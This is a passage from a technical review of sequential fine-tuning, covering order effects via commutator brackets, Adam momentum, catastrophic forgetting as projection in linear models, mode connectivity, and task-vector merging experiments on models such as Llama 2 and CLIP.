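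A 33-degree rotation in a plane moves every line through the minimum. Descent on a single loss in a fixed metric can't produce such a rotation, because there are always some lines through the minimum on which a small displacement stays, though it may cross to the other side. This is true for any number of steps and for any loss with a well-defined Hessian at the minimum, quadratic or not.

The rotation in this example is small in absolute terms because it affects only the last hundredth of the distance. Three short stages usually produce no rotation, because their combined update is close to a single step on the summed loss. They can produce one when that loss has nearly equal curvature in several directions, which is hard to rule out with billions of weights. The example proves that an effective loss can fail to exist even when the same weights are best for every stage, but it doesn't show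 how often this happens in language models.

### How well does the bracket predict real training?

*The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) used the bracket to predict which of two training orders would give the lower loss on a third dataset, E. If the two endpoints differ by η²b, their losses on E differ by about η² g_E · b, where g_E is the gradient of the loss on E. The sign of g_E · b therefore predicts the better order without running either. A program can compute H_B g_A and H_A g_B directly, without building the Hessians, and each product takes about as much compute as two gradients.

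The SFT datasets were categories of instructions, and the DPO datasets were subsets of preference data. Both tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. A longer test trained Llama-3.2-1B on next-token prediction with different kinds of text. Sweeney computed each prediction once, before training. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Steps per dataset | SFT | DPO | Next-token prediction (Llama) |
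|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1% | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| 5 | – | – | 94.3% |
| 10 | – | – | 89.4% |
| 20 | 73.1% | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| 50 | – | – | 65.3% |

A simpler rule is to train last on the dataset whose gradient is better aligned with the gradient of E. In one comparison on Llama, this rule was right 77.5% of the time and the bracket was right 93.6% of the time, so curvature adds information beyond gradient alignment. With three datasets, summing the pairwise scores picked the best of the six orders in 87.5% of trials.

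Most of these language-model tests trained only 1 to 2% of the weights, all in the final layer. When Sweeney trained parts of the last eight layers of Llama instead, accuracy was 80.9%. In the Llama test, the two orders differed in loss by only about 0.0003 on average after one step per dataset at a learning rate of 0.001. Accuracy had fallen to 65.3% by 50 steps, and real stages have thousands, so the bracket at the start of training is probably a poor guide to the effect of reordering whole stages.

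Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, studied longer runs of several hundred steps per task on small image-recognition networks. For single steps with η up to 0.01, the measured difference was 0.99 to 1.00 times the predicted one. Over whole runs, forgetting of task A nearly equaled the difference in loss A between the two orders. Kwapong points out that this is nearly true by construction, since a task trained last ends near its own optimum.

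The size of the bracket during the first 20 steps on B helped predict the order effect at the end of the run. The rank correlation was 0.68 to 0.83 when the network had learned A well, but only 0.03 and 0.29 in two tests where it had half-learned A. In those tests, A's gradient was still large, so each step on B changed loss A directly through its slope, and curvature mattered less. Language-model stages usually stop before reaching a minimum, so they may be closer to the half-learned case, where the order effect is harder to predict.

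*First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko, 2026) tested the formula more strictly on transformers, the type of network behind language models. The experiments used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Across seven models with up to 7 billion parameters, the median ratio of the measured difference between the two orders to the predicted difference was 1.002. The learning rate at which this difference reached 10% of the distance moved varied by more than a factor of 1,000 across models and pairs of tasks. In 15 of 41 cases, it reached 10% at step sizes where the slope alone still predicted the effect of a single update well, so two updates can each be predictable when their combination is not. In full fine-tuning of three smaller models, order effects were typically about four times as strong as with LoRA, and up to 60 times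 as strong.

The close agreement depended on computing the bracket from the same examples that the model then trained on. In a test with rules fixed in advance, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko computed it from one sample, trained on a second and measured the effects on a third. The median cosine between the predicted and measured differences was 0.04, compared with 0.999 when the samples were the same, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Predicting no effect would have been far more accurate than using the bracket. One problem with the test was that the planned step size was outside the allowed range for 73 of 120 combinations, but the prediction also failed on the other 47.

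Sweeney's better results don't contradict this. Sweeney needed only the sign of a difference in loss, while Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also needed its size and drew separate examples for the prediction and for the training. They used only 60 examples per task, and larger samples might give a more stable bracket. The formula is well confirmed as a description of what two particular updates do, but it does not yet give reliable forecasts for two datasets.

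The bracket can also be computed between two individual training examples. In one 2026 measurement, order mattered more for features whose probabilities the loss function modelled badly. The bad modelling has been proposed as the cause of the order effect, but this is still a hypothesis.

Order also leaves a trace in the weights. In *Commutator Memory* (2026), Sweeney compared pairs of models trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders, with one step on each dataset. Comparing the difference between their weights with the bracket identified each model's order in 92% of cases. The effect on outputs was concentrated in relatively few tokens. In one 4-billion-parameter model, making ten of these tokens less likely closed a median of 32% of the loss gap between the orders. The trace fades with further training, so these results don't show that the effect of an early ordering choice lasts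 until training ends.

### What changes with Adam?

Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant such as AdamW, and rarely with plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients, called momentum, and bases each weight update on that average. It also keeps a running average of squared gradients and uses it to scale each weight's step separately.

With momentum, order matters even to first order in η. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) gives the weight each gradient receives. If the running average of gradients keeps a fraction β of its old value at every step, the gradient from step r has a total weight of 1 − β^(K−r+1) by step K. With β = 0.9 and two steps, the first gradient has a weight of 0.19 and the second only 0.10, because most of the second has yet to be applied. Swapping A and B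 therefore changes the result by 0.09η(g_B − g_A), even if neither loss has any curvature.

Sweeney confirmed this on Pythia-1B. The effect of update order grew as the learning rate η to the power 1.99 with plain gradient descent, 1.00 with momentum, and near 1 with AdamW.

For long stages, this extra effect matters less than the effect of curvature, which keeps growing with the length of the stages. By the same formula, the extra effect levels off at 9η(g_B − g_A) when β = 0.9, because only the last few dozen gradients have not yet been fully applied. This calculation treats the gradients as constant and ignores the average of squared gradients, which usually covers more steps.

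That second average also affects the search for an effective loss because it scales each weight's update separately, which Rukhovich and colleagues note amounts to using a metric that changes during training. Even a single stage with Adam is therefore not descent in a fixed metric, so the natural comparison for a sequence of stages is joint training with Adam.

The ordinary bracket is a poor predictor for AdamW. In *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, its accuracy was 47.7%, 51.3%, 57.1% and 46.7% after 5, 10, 20 and 50 steps per dataset, which is close to guessing. A version that accounted for Adam's averages reached 59.6% at 10 steps. Rukhovich and colleagues had slightly better results when they trained a small GPT-2 model on English and Russian with Adam. They kept the total amount of each language fixed, but gave one a larger share for the first 4,000 steps and the other a larger share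 for the next 4,000. The model generally ended up better at the language that had the larger share last. The bracket predicted the direction of the changes at three of four checkpoints, but not their size. Four checkpoints are too few to outweigh Sweeney's 1,020 trials.

Adam's sensitivity to order also makes it harder to compare training procedures. In *Optimizer Memory*, Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B for 512 steps on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 random shuffles of each. At the highest learning rate, 43.7% of comparisons between single runs gave the opposite answer to the average over all shuffles. The two mixtures differed very little, so a larger effect would be easier to detect. But researchers who run each order of the stages only once can easily mistake the effect of shuffling for an effect of the stages.

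## What does a long later stage keep of an earlier one?

A long later stage mostly keeps the changes from the earlier stage that don't affect the later loss. The other changes fade, however important they were for the earlier loss. For quadratic losses, an exact formula shows how much survives and where sequential training differs from joint training.

### Two stages run to convergence

In the two-weight example, loss A is ½(θ1 − 1)², loss B is ½(θ1 + θ2)², and both weights start at 0. Suppose each stage now runs until its loss stops falling. Training on A changes only θ1 and ends at (1, 0). The gradient of B has two equal entries, so training on B then lowers both weights by the same amount until they sum to zero, at (0.5, −0.5). This second stage raises the squared error on A, (θ1 − 1)², from 0 to 0.25.

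If the B stage comes first, it changes nothing, because the starting point already has zero loss on B. Training on A then ends at (1, 0), where the squared error on B is 1.

Joint training reaches (1, −1), the only minimum of every positive weighted sum of A and B, where both losses are zero. Neither sequence ends there or comes close to zero on both losses, so claim 2 fails for both orders, even on a loose reading of "minimises". Claim 3 fails because the two orders end at different points. A theorem about SFT followed by DPO establishes a similar shortfall for those two losses.

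Running the same two stages again and again does reach the joint solution:

| Cycle | After A | After B | Squared error on A after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | (0.75, −0.75) | 0.0625 |
| 3 | (1, −0.75) | (0.875, −0.875) | 0.0156 |
| 4 | (1, −0.875) | (0.9375, −0.9375) | 0.0039 |

Each cycle halves the remaining distance to (1, −1). After ten cycles, both weights are within 0.001 of it.

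Repeating full stages works here only because A and B share a minimum. Suppose instead that a single weight is trained on the losses ½θ² and ½(θ − 1)², whose sum is lowest at 0.5. Full stages move the weight back and forth between 0 and 1 forever. If each stage moves the weight only half the distance to its loss's minimum, the weight ends up alternating between 0.33 and 0.67, and if each moves it a tenth of the distance, between 0.47 and 0.53. So when the losses conflict, the stages have to be short as well as repeated to keep the weight near the minimum of the sum.

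*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) proves a general version of this for single gradient steps on randomly drawn convex losses (losses with no separate valleys). After T steps, the bound on how far the joint loss exceeds its minimum has two parts. The first shrinks roughly as 1/T. The second is proportional to the learning rate and to how much the separate gradients differ at the joint minimum, and it vanishes if all the losses share that minimum.

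### A stopped stage is a loss with an anchor

Most real stages stop before they converge. To see what such a stage minimises, let θ_A be the weights it starts from, θ_B a minimum of the quadratic loss B, and H_B the Hessian of B. With very small steps, training follows gradient flow, a smooth path on which the weights always move straight downhill. After time t, which is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps, the weights are at

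θ(t) = θ_B + exp(−H_B t)(θ_A − θ_B)

The matrix exp(−H_B t) has the same eigenvectors as H_B. Along an eigenvector where B has curvature h, it multiplies the distance to θ_B by e^(−ht).

Now consider a different procedure, which fully minimises loss B plus a penalty for leaving θ_A:

L_B(θ) + ½(θ − θ_A)ᵀ M (θ − θ_A)

At the minimum, the gradient is zero, so H_B(θ − θ_B) + M(θ − θ_A) = 0. Suppose M has the same axes as H_B, and let m be its strength along an axis where B has curvature h. Solving for θ shows that a fraction m/(h + m) of the original distance to θ_B remains. The two procedures give the same weights if m/(h + m) = e^(−ht), which means m = h/(e^(ht) − 1). In matrix form,

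M = H_B (exp(H_B t) − I)⁻¹

with m = 1/t along any axis where B is flat. A stopped stage on B is therefore equivalent to complete training on B with an anchor at the starting weights. The table gives the anchor's strength after a time of t = 10.

| Curvature of B | Share of the distance to θ_B that remains | Strength of the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.095 |
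| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Where B curves strongly, almost nothing of the starting point survives. Where B is flat, all of it does.

If A is also quadratic and its stage has converged, the joint loss A + B has the same form and differs only in having the Hessian of A in place of M. M depends only on B and on how long the second stage runs. In sequential training, A affects the result only through the point where its stage ended, so the later stage starts at a minimum of A but doesn't use A's curvature, which measures how steeply A rises in each direction. Elastic weight consolidation adds an estimate of this curvature.

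In the two-weight example, running B for t = 1 from (1, 0) ends at about (0.57, −0.43). The anchor matrix M has rows (0.66, −0.34) and (−0.34, 0.66), so its penalty is the same for moving either weight alone. The Hessian of A penalizes only changes in θ1. Joint training can therefore satisfy B by lowering θ2 without raising A's loss, but the sequential stage lowers both weights equally, which raises A's loss.

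Two first-stage losses with the same endpoint lead to the same weights after B, even when joint training would give different results. Let A′ = ½(θ1 − 1)² + ½θ2², which depends on both weights. From (0, 0), training on A′ ends at (1, 0), as it does with A, so a full B stage again ends at (0.5, −0.5). However, A + B has its minimum at (1, −1), while A′ + B has its minimum at (⅔, −⅓).

When M is a multiple of A's Hessian, the stopped stage does minimise a weighted sum of the two losses, and the stage's length sets the weighting. This is always true if the model has only one parameter, as in the earlier example with pulls towards 0 and 1. With many parameters, the two losses must curve along the same axes and in exactly the right proportions.

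The formula assumes a quadratic loss and plain gradient descent, so it is only a rough guide for a language model. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) proves a related result for long sequences of linear tasks. Adding an explicit penalty to each stage and stopping each stage early both reduce to taking one gradient step per stage on a modified loss.

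### Stages as projections

As a stage runs longer, its anchor weakens towards zero, but the anchor still determines which of B's minima the weights reach. In a linear model, they reach the minimum nearest to where the stage began, which is the orthogonal projection of the starting weights onto the set of B's minima.

In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) used this picture to find the worst possible forgetting. Their model is linear regression with more weights than data, so every task has infinitely many perfect fits. They assume at least one setting of the weights fits all the tasks. Each stage runs to convergence and multiplies the weights' displacement from this joint solution by a projection matrix, which can shorten the displacement but never lengthen it. They measure forgetting as the average squared error on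 the tasks seen so far, scaled so it can't exceed 1.

With two tasks, forgetting depends on the angles between their sets of solutions. The model forgets nothing if every angle is 0 or 90 degrees. After one cycle through both tasks, forgetting is greatest at 45 degrees, the angle between the two lines of minima in the two-weight example. With more cycles, the angle that causes the most forgetting gets smaller, because training makes little progress per cycle when the solution sets are nearly parallel. After ten cycles that angle is about 13 degrees, and forgetting is at most 0.0094.

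A single pass through many tasks can make a model forget the earlier ones almost completely. Suppose 91 tasks have solution lines in a plane that all cross at one point, each line turned one degree from the last. The model starts on the first line, at a distance of 1 from the crossing. Each later stage multiplies that distance by cos 1°, or about 0.99985, so after 90 more stages it is still 0.986. But the model's displacement from the crossing has turned through 90 degrees, and its squared error on the first task has risen from 0 to 0.97. Training on the last task directly after the first would have taken the model to the crossing, which solves every task. Evron and colleagues use this principle to build a sequence with most of the tasks crowded near the first one, and show that average forgetting can come arbitrarily close to 1.

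Cycling through the tasks rules this out. For T tasks with d weights, after k stages in a repeating order, Evron and colleagues prove that forgetting is at most

T² · min(1/√k, d/k)

The proof covers three or more tasks and more than T full cycles. The bound's first term doesn't depend on the number of weights, so it holds for models of any size, but it is very weak. With four tasks, it guarantees forgetting below 0.01 only after 2.56 million stages. The lower bound shows only that some sets of four tasks need about 25 stages.

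The weights can approach the joint solution far more slowly than the errors fall. If two tasks have solution lines one degree apart, halving the distance to the joint solution takes about 4,550 stages. Yet the average error after each full cycle never exceeds 0.00015, because every point on one line is close to the other. Such a model meets the loose version of claim 2 from the start, since its losses are about as low as joint training would give, but its weights are far from the joint solution. On an input outside both tasks, it could give quite different predictions from a jointly trained model.

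If training cycles through the stages endlessly, their order stops affecting the result. The weights converge to the joint solution nearest the starting point, as they would under gradient descent on any positive weighted sum of the losses. But developers of language models usually run a few stages once each, so the limit and the bound are of little use for understanding their models.

### Random and greedy orders

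Drawing each task at random gives better guarantees than a fixed cycle. Evron and colleagues proved that expected forgetting is then bounded in proportion to d/k, where d is the number of weights and k is the number of stages, regardless of the number of tasks. This bound is too large to be useful for a model with billions of weights. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) treats a converged stage as a single gradient step on a modified loss and obtains a bound proportional to 1/k^(1/4) for any number of weights. It also proves that a random order prevents catastrophic forgetting in long sequences even if no task repeats.

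The best possible rate is 1/k. One reason to expect this rate is that each projection reduces the squared distance to the joint solution by the squared length of the move. With suitably scaled data, this reduction equals the model's error on the task just before training on it. The reductions can't add up to more than the initial squared distance, which is at most 1, so the average error over k stages is at most 1/k.

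That argument covers the average over the run, but a developer keeps only the last model. Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, report a proof that the last model is nearly as good, with an expected error of at most 3/(k + 1) after k random stages. The proof, found with the help of Gemini and ChatGPT, compares a run of k + 1 random stages with the same run after deleting one stage. Because the stages are drawn independently, the shortened run is statistically the same as a run of k stages, and the effects of all k + 1 possible deletions add up to a bounded total. The theorem was written for a 1937 method that solves linear equations one at a time, but it also applies to whole tasks. In expectation, about 300 random stages are enough to bring the average error below 0.01.

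Choosing the task order might work better than leaving it random. In *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) pick the remaining task that would move the weights furthest, or the one with the largest current error. Both rules favor long moves, which remove more of the distance to the joint solution, so the next task tends to be very unlike the last. In their experiments, this beat a random order on 50 synthetic regression tasks and on 50 image-classification tasks, where they trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed network.

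For the worst case, though, Tsipory and colleagues construct tasks on which a single greedy pass ends with an average loss of nearly ⅛, no matter how many tasks there are. A random order would do well on the same tasks. Allowing the greedy order to repeat tasks guarantees a loss that shrinks as 1/k^(1/3). They also suggest starting greedily and switching to a random order once the moves become small, which keeps the random order's guarantee.

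Two endpoints can be equally far from the joint solution and still differ in average loss, because one lies closer to the other tasks' solutions. It therefore helps to finish on a task that resembles the rest. A typical language-model pipeline does the reverse, moving from broad text to increasingly narrow data. The result is for linear models, though, so it's hard to say how worrying it is for language models.

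### Where the linear picture breaks down

In a linear model, the solutions to each task form a flat set, and repeated projection always finds a point where the sets meet. In a neural network, the sets are usually curved. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) shows that repeated projection can then fail to find such a point, even with only two tasks and four weights.

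Their model computes (u1² − v1²)x1 + (u2² − v2²)x2, and each task is to make the output at least 1 on a single input. The two inputs are close to (1/9, 1) and (1/9, −1). Starting from zero, the smallest parameter change that solves the first task is to raise u2, and the smallest that then solves the second is to undo that and raise v2. Solving both requires using x1, which has the same sign in each input but is so small that u1 must be at least 2. No stage changes u1, so the model alternates between the two solutions forever and always fails one of the tasks badly. If a single stage contained both inputs, the same idealised training would have to use u1 and would solve both tasks.

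Schliserman and colleagues also prove that alternation converges quickly if it starts close enough to a joint solution. They argue that this may apply to large pretrained models, which often have low loss on a new task before any fine-tuning. That's a reasonable guess for tasks that resemble the pretraining data. But low loss doesn't guarantee that the weights are close to a joint solution, as the example of the nearly parallel lines shows. Some post-training stages also teach behaviour that base models rarely show.

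### Is the joint solution nearby?

Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, looked for the joint solution in small image-recognition networks. They trained a network on one task, then trained one copy of it on the second task alone and another copy on both tasks together. They measured the loss at points along the straight lines between the three sets of weights.

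The loss on task 1 stayed low along the line from the first-task weights to the joint weights, and the loss on task 2 stayed low along the line from the sequential weights to the joint weights. The loss on task 1 rose only along the line from the first-task weights to the sequential weights. This pattern held for up to 20 tasks in a row. It depended on the shared starting point, and it disappeared when the researchers destroyed the structure the tasks shared.

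Sequential training can stop well short of the joint solution even when a low-loss path connects the two. This happens in the two-weight example, which has exactly this geometry. The first-task weights are (1, 0), the sequential weights are (0.5, −0.5) and the joint weights are (1, −1). Loss A is zero along the line from (1, 0) to (1, −1), and loss B is zero along the line from (0.5, −0.5) to (1, −1). Because loss B is flat between the sequential and joint weights, its gradient doesn't move the weights towards the joint solution. Someone who has the old data can easily reach better weights along a low-loss path, but training on the new data alone won't follow it.

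A short move can also cause more forgetting than a long one. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that the sequential weights were closer to the first-task weights than the joint weights were, even though the sequential model had forgotten more. The same pattern appears in the two-weight example, where the sequential weights are 0.71 from the first-task weights and the joint weights are 1 away. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' experiments, the sequential move overlapped with the directions in which task 1's loss curved most steeply, while the joint move was nearly perpendicular to them. When they trained for 20 passes through the data instead of 5, both moves began in directions of low curvature, yet the sequential model still forgot. The curvature must have changed along the way, so even an exact Hessian at the end of task 1 would not have predicted the forgetting.

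Keeping a small sample of an earlier stage's data gives later training a rough estimate of that stage's loss. In *Rehearsal revealed*, Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021) stored 50 or 100 examples per task and mixed them into later training. Networks trained this way stayed in the first task's low-loss region or at its edge, whereas networks trained with plain fine-tuning left it. The rehearsal-trained networks also memorised the stored examples and ended up near the edge of the region, where loss was still low on those examples but higher on new ones from the same task.

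### Tests in language models

The closest test in large language models compares separate branches instead of sequential and joint training. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining copies of OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on different domains, such as mathematics and instructions, then averaged the weights of two copies in varying proportions. For a small model with little pretraining, the averaged models scored worse at mathematics than the average of the two copies' scores, weighted in the same proportions. For larger models with trillions of tokens of pretraining, they scored better than that average. Even so, averaging the weights did worse than training one model on a mixture of the data. Joint training also did better in the image networks, where low-loss lines were common too.

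*Forget About It* (2025) uses such lines during training. The method repeatedly moves a language model's weights part of the way back to a fixed checkpoint from an earlier task while the model learns a new one, so it needs no old data. The tests include moving from mathematics to law and from mathematics to code. This amounts to a stronger anchor and has the same limitation as the anchor above. In the two-weight example, every point between (1, 0) and (0.5, −0.5) returns to (0.5, −0.5) when training on B resumes, so moving back can trade one loss against the other but can't reach (1, −1).

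A model can score low on an earlier task after a later stage and still keep much of what it learned. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained on a series of tasks, including finance questions. Its finance score fell to zero after a stage of science questions, then recovered to 62% after the next task. That task is unlikely to have taught the model finance from scratch, so most of the ability was probably still in the weights.

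The effect of a later stage can also depend heavily on what came before it. In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning a base model to generate images barely affected its text. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, went from 13.71 to 13.78. When the same image training followed a text fine-tune, the model produced only whitespace, and the next stage of training restored its text. On a quadratic loss, gradient flow never moves two models' weights further apart when both go through the same stage. If the loss were quadratic here, a modest text fine-tune would be unlikely to make the image training so much more damaging, so the anchor formula probably doesn't describe cases like this well.

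*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that forgetting is largely avoidable. It traces the problem to drift in the model's predictions on its pretraining data, and greatly reduces it with a penalty computed on that data. Text generated by the model can substitute for the pretraining data, even after instruction tuning. This penalty rises when the model gets worse at the old data, whereas a simple penalty on changes to the weights may not. The model also needs enough capacity for both the old data and the new. Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters and a single new task, so it's less clear how well the penalty works over a long series of stages.

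## Do the weight changes from separate fine-tunes add up?

The weight changes from short, separate fine-tunes of a pretrained model often add up, at least roughly. A developer can fine-tune several copies of one base model, add all their weight changes to the base, and get a single model that handles all the tasks, though usually not as well as each copy handles its own. The order of addition makes no difference because every copy starts from the same base. In sequential training, each stage starts where the previous one ended, so this result may not apply.

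A task vector is the weights after a fine-tune minus the weights before it. If θ₀ is the base model and θ_A is the copy trained on task A, then τ_A = θ_A − θ₀. Task arithmetic combines these vectors into a new model,

θ₀ + α(τ_A + τ_B + …)

where the scaling factor α sets how much of each change to keep. Developers usually try several values of α and keep the one that works best on held-out data.

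Task arithmetic dates from 2022. In the original experiments, adding task vectors improved models on several tasks at once, and subtracting a vector made a model worse at that vector's task. When four tasks were related by analogy ("A is to B as C is to D"), combining the vectors of three improved performance on the fourth without using any of its data.

### One gradient step adds exactly

Suppose each fine-tune is a single gradient step, computed on all of that task's data, with learning rate η. The task vectors are then −ηg_A and −ηg_B, with both gradients taken at the base weights. Adding them gives

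θ₀ + α(τ_A + τ_B) = θ₀ − αη(g_A + g_B)

which is one step of joint training on L_A + L_B with learning rate αη. The equality is exact and holds for any number of tasks, as Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, point out.

The two procedures separate at the second step. In joint training, the second gradient reflects the first step on both tasks, but in a separate fine-tune it reflects only the first step on that task. For two tasks, two steps and α = 1, the added weights minus the joint weights come to

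−η²(H_B g_A + H_A g_B) + O(η³)

Zhou and colleagues prove that the gap is still of order η² for longer fine-tunes and bound its size for simple feed-forward networks. The commutator contains the same two products, but with one subtracted from the other.

In the theorem, each epoch (one pass through the data) is a single step. Ordinary fine-tuning takes many steps per epoch on small batches, often with Adam, so the exact result doesn't apply to it.

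To test whether this holds over longer training, Zhou and colleagues measured gradients on seven image-classification benchmarks. The first epoch generally contributed the largest share of the total gradient length, though less clearly for satellite images and textures. Gradients from the first five epochs all had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient. Merging copies trained for one epoch worked about as well as merging fully trained copies.

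So the first epoch sets much of the direction of a fine-tune. But a gradient with a cosine of 0.8 still has a perpendicular part 0.6 times its length, so later steps could still depend substantially on earlier training.

Zhou and colleagues also describe repeating the addition in rounds. Each round fine-tunes the copies briefly, adds their task vectors and starts the next round from the merged model. For the same total amount of training, merging more often gave better results. This fits the theorem, since merging after every full-batch step is the same as joint training. The procedure also resembles the schedules that alternate between short stages, which ended close to the joint result in the two-weight example.

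### When do the outputs add?

Adding weights is useful only if the outputs combine sensibly. Close to the base model, one can approximate a network's output on an input x by a straight-line formula:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)ᵀ∇f(x; θ₀)

This is the tangent-space approximation. Where it is accurate, the output changes from two task vectors add up.

That still doesn't guarantee that the merged model can do both tasks. The two-weight example, with losses A = ½(θ1 − 1)² and B = ½(θ1 + θ2)², describes a model whose outputs are exactly linear in its weights. Training fully on A gives the task vector τ_A = (1, 0), and training on B gives the zero vector. Their sum leaves loss A at zero and loss B at ½, while joint training brings both to zero. Scaling the sum by α doesn't fix this, because even the best choice, α = ½, leaves a loss of 0.125 on each task. Addition fails here because τ_A changes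 the output that B depends on.

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) identifies the missing condition as weight disentanglement, which requires each task vector to change the model's outputs only on its own task's inputs. The merged model then behaves as if only τ_A had been added when the input comes from task A, and like the base model when the input is outside every task. The definition assumes that the tasks share no inputs.

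They tested the idea on CLIP, a family of models pretrained to match images with text, using eight image-classification tasks. First they put the fine-tuned weights into the tangent-space formula. Accuracy on single tasks dropped well below that of the real network, so fine-tuning had moved the models outside the region where the formula is accurate. Addition worked reasonably well anyway:

| Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after adding eight task vectors | Share of the separate copies' accuracy |
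|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest CLIP model | 48.4% | 71.4% | 76.5% |
| Largest CLIP model | 64.4% | 85.1% | 88.8% |

Linearity does help. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained the tangent-space version of each model directly, adding the weight changes gave 76.5% accuracy on the smallest model and 88.5% on the largest. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) repeated the test with ordinary fine-tuning on CLIP and on T5, a family of text models. The merged models kept between 77% and 91% of the separate copies' accuracy.

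Disentanglement seems to come from pretraining. When trained from random weights on each task separately, the smallest CLIP architecture averaged 48.5% on those tasks. After the weight changes were added together, it scored 5.5%, close to the untrained network's 5.3%. Even in pretrained models, interference between tasks was small only near the base weights and grew when the scaling factors went above 1.

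According to *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024), the internal features of a model with two added task vectors are also close to the sum of the features from two models, each with one of the vectors. It is unclear why adding features should produce a model that can do both tasks.

Training can also encourage disentanglement. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) penalizes each fine-tune for changing the model's outputs on the other tasks, using curvature information from those tasks. Elastic weight consolidation uses the same kind of information about an earlier stage to penalize changes in a later one. Neither penalty would make much difference if plain addition already left the outputs on other tasks unchanged.

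### Three ways to add a skill to Llama 2

*Merge to Learn* (Morrison, Smith and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct comparison of sequential training, joint training and adding weight changes. It uses a base model that is now old, Meta's Llama 2 7B from 2023. The researchers first trained a general assistant on about 275,000 examples that excluded science, most coding and refusals, then tried to add those skills back.

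The science experiments used about 61,000 examples of tasks based on research papers. They compared three methods, which were continuing to fine-tune the assistant on science data, retraining the base model on general and science data together, and training a separate copy of the base model on science, then adding its task vector to the assistant. Each method had five versions with either different amounts of science data or different scaling factors, and the comparison used the version with the best science score on held-out data.

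| Method | General skills | Science | Training steps for all five versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant before adding science | 49.9 | 27.9 | – |
| Continued fine-tuning | 33.7 | 40.6 | 1,005 |
| Retraining on the mixture | 50.6 | 37.8 | 11,766 |
| Separate training, then merging | 47.1 | 38.2 | 479 |

Merging came close to joint training on both scores while using about 4% as many training steps. Continued fine-tuning gave the best science score but lowered the general skill score by 16 points.

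About 70% of that general loss came from one of the five benchmarks, AlpacaEval, which scores open-ended answers. The AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 17.0, while the score on a broad knowledge test fell from 49.6 to 46.0. The science stage may have affected the model's writing more than its knowledge.

Morrison and colleagues then added the weight changes for science, coding and safety together. The safety data paired harmful requests with refusals. The last column below shows how often the model answered harmless prompts that look harmful.

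| Method | General | Science | Coding | Safety | Compliance with safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant before adding skills | 49.9 | 27.8 | 37.6 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| Continued fine-tuning | 40.3 | 37.9 | 58.2 | 99.8 | 16.0 |
| Retraining on the mixture | 50.1 | 39.2 | 57.9 | 95.0 | 37.2 |
| Separate training, then merging | 51.1 | 26.6 | 45.3 | 84.0 | 93.2 |

The merged model's science score was below that of the assistant with no science training. To find out why, Morrison and colleagues merged the vectors in pairs. Adding only the safety vector lowered the science score by 2.2 points, and adding only the coding vector lowered it by 2.9. Adding both lowered it by 9.0, to 18.8, which is well above the 5.1-point sum of the separate effects. TIES and DARE, two merging methods designed to reduce interference, gave science scores of 28.0 and 24.7, which is little or no improvement.

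The merged model answered far more of the safe prompts, but this may be partly because its refusal training was applied more weakly. The researchers scaled each vector by the size of its dataset relative to the general data, which gave a scale of about 0.24 for safety, and the merged model also scored lower on safety. The weaker scaling probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In a separate test with safety as the only new skill, the researchers tried five amounts of safety data for retraining and picked the best compromise. Compliance with safe prompts still fell by 40%, compared with 6% for merging, though retraining raised the safety score more (87% against 73%).

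### Newer and larger models

Much of the theory of task arithmetic comes from image models, and *Dynamic Model Merging Made Slim* (2026) describes language models as harder to merge because their abilities are more varied. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) notes that attempts to explain merging have also dealt almost entirely with models trained by SFT. We therefore have less reason to expect the explanations to hold for reinforcement learning.

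In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen3-32B, an open model, for Russian-language office work and compared joint and separate training at both stages. In SFT, a single model trained on all the data did about as well as models trained on one domain each, so they kept the joint model. It scored 66.0 on their internal chat benchmark, against 62.2 for separate training, and 68.6 against 69.4 on English function calling, where the model has to call software tools correctly.

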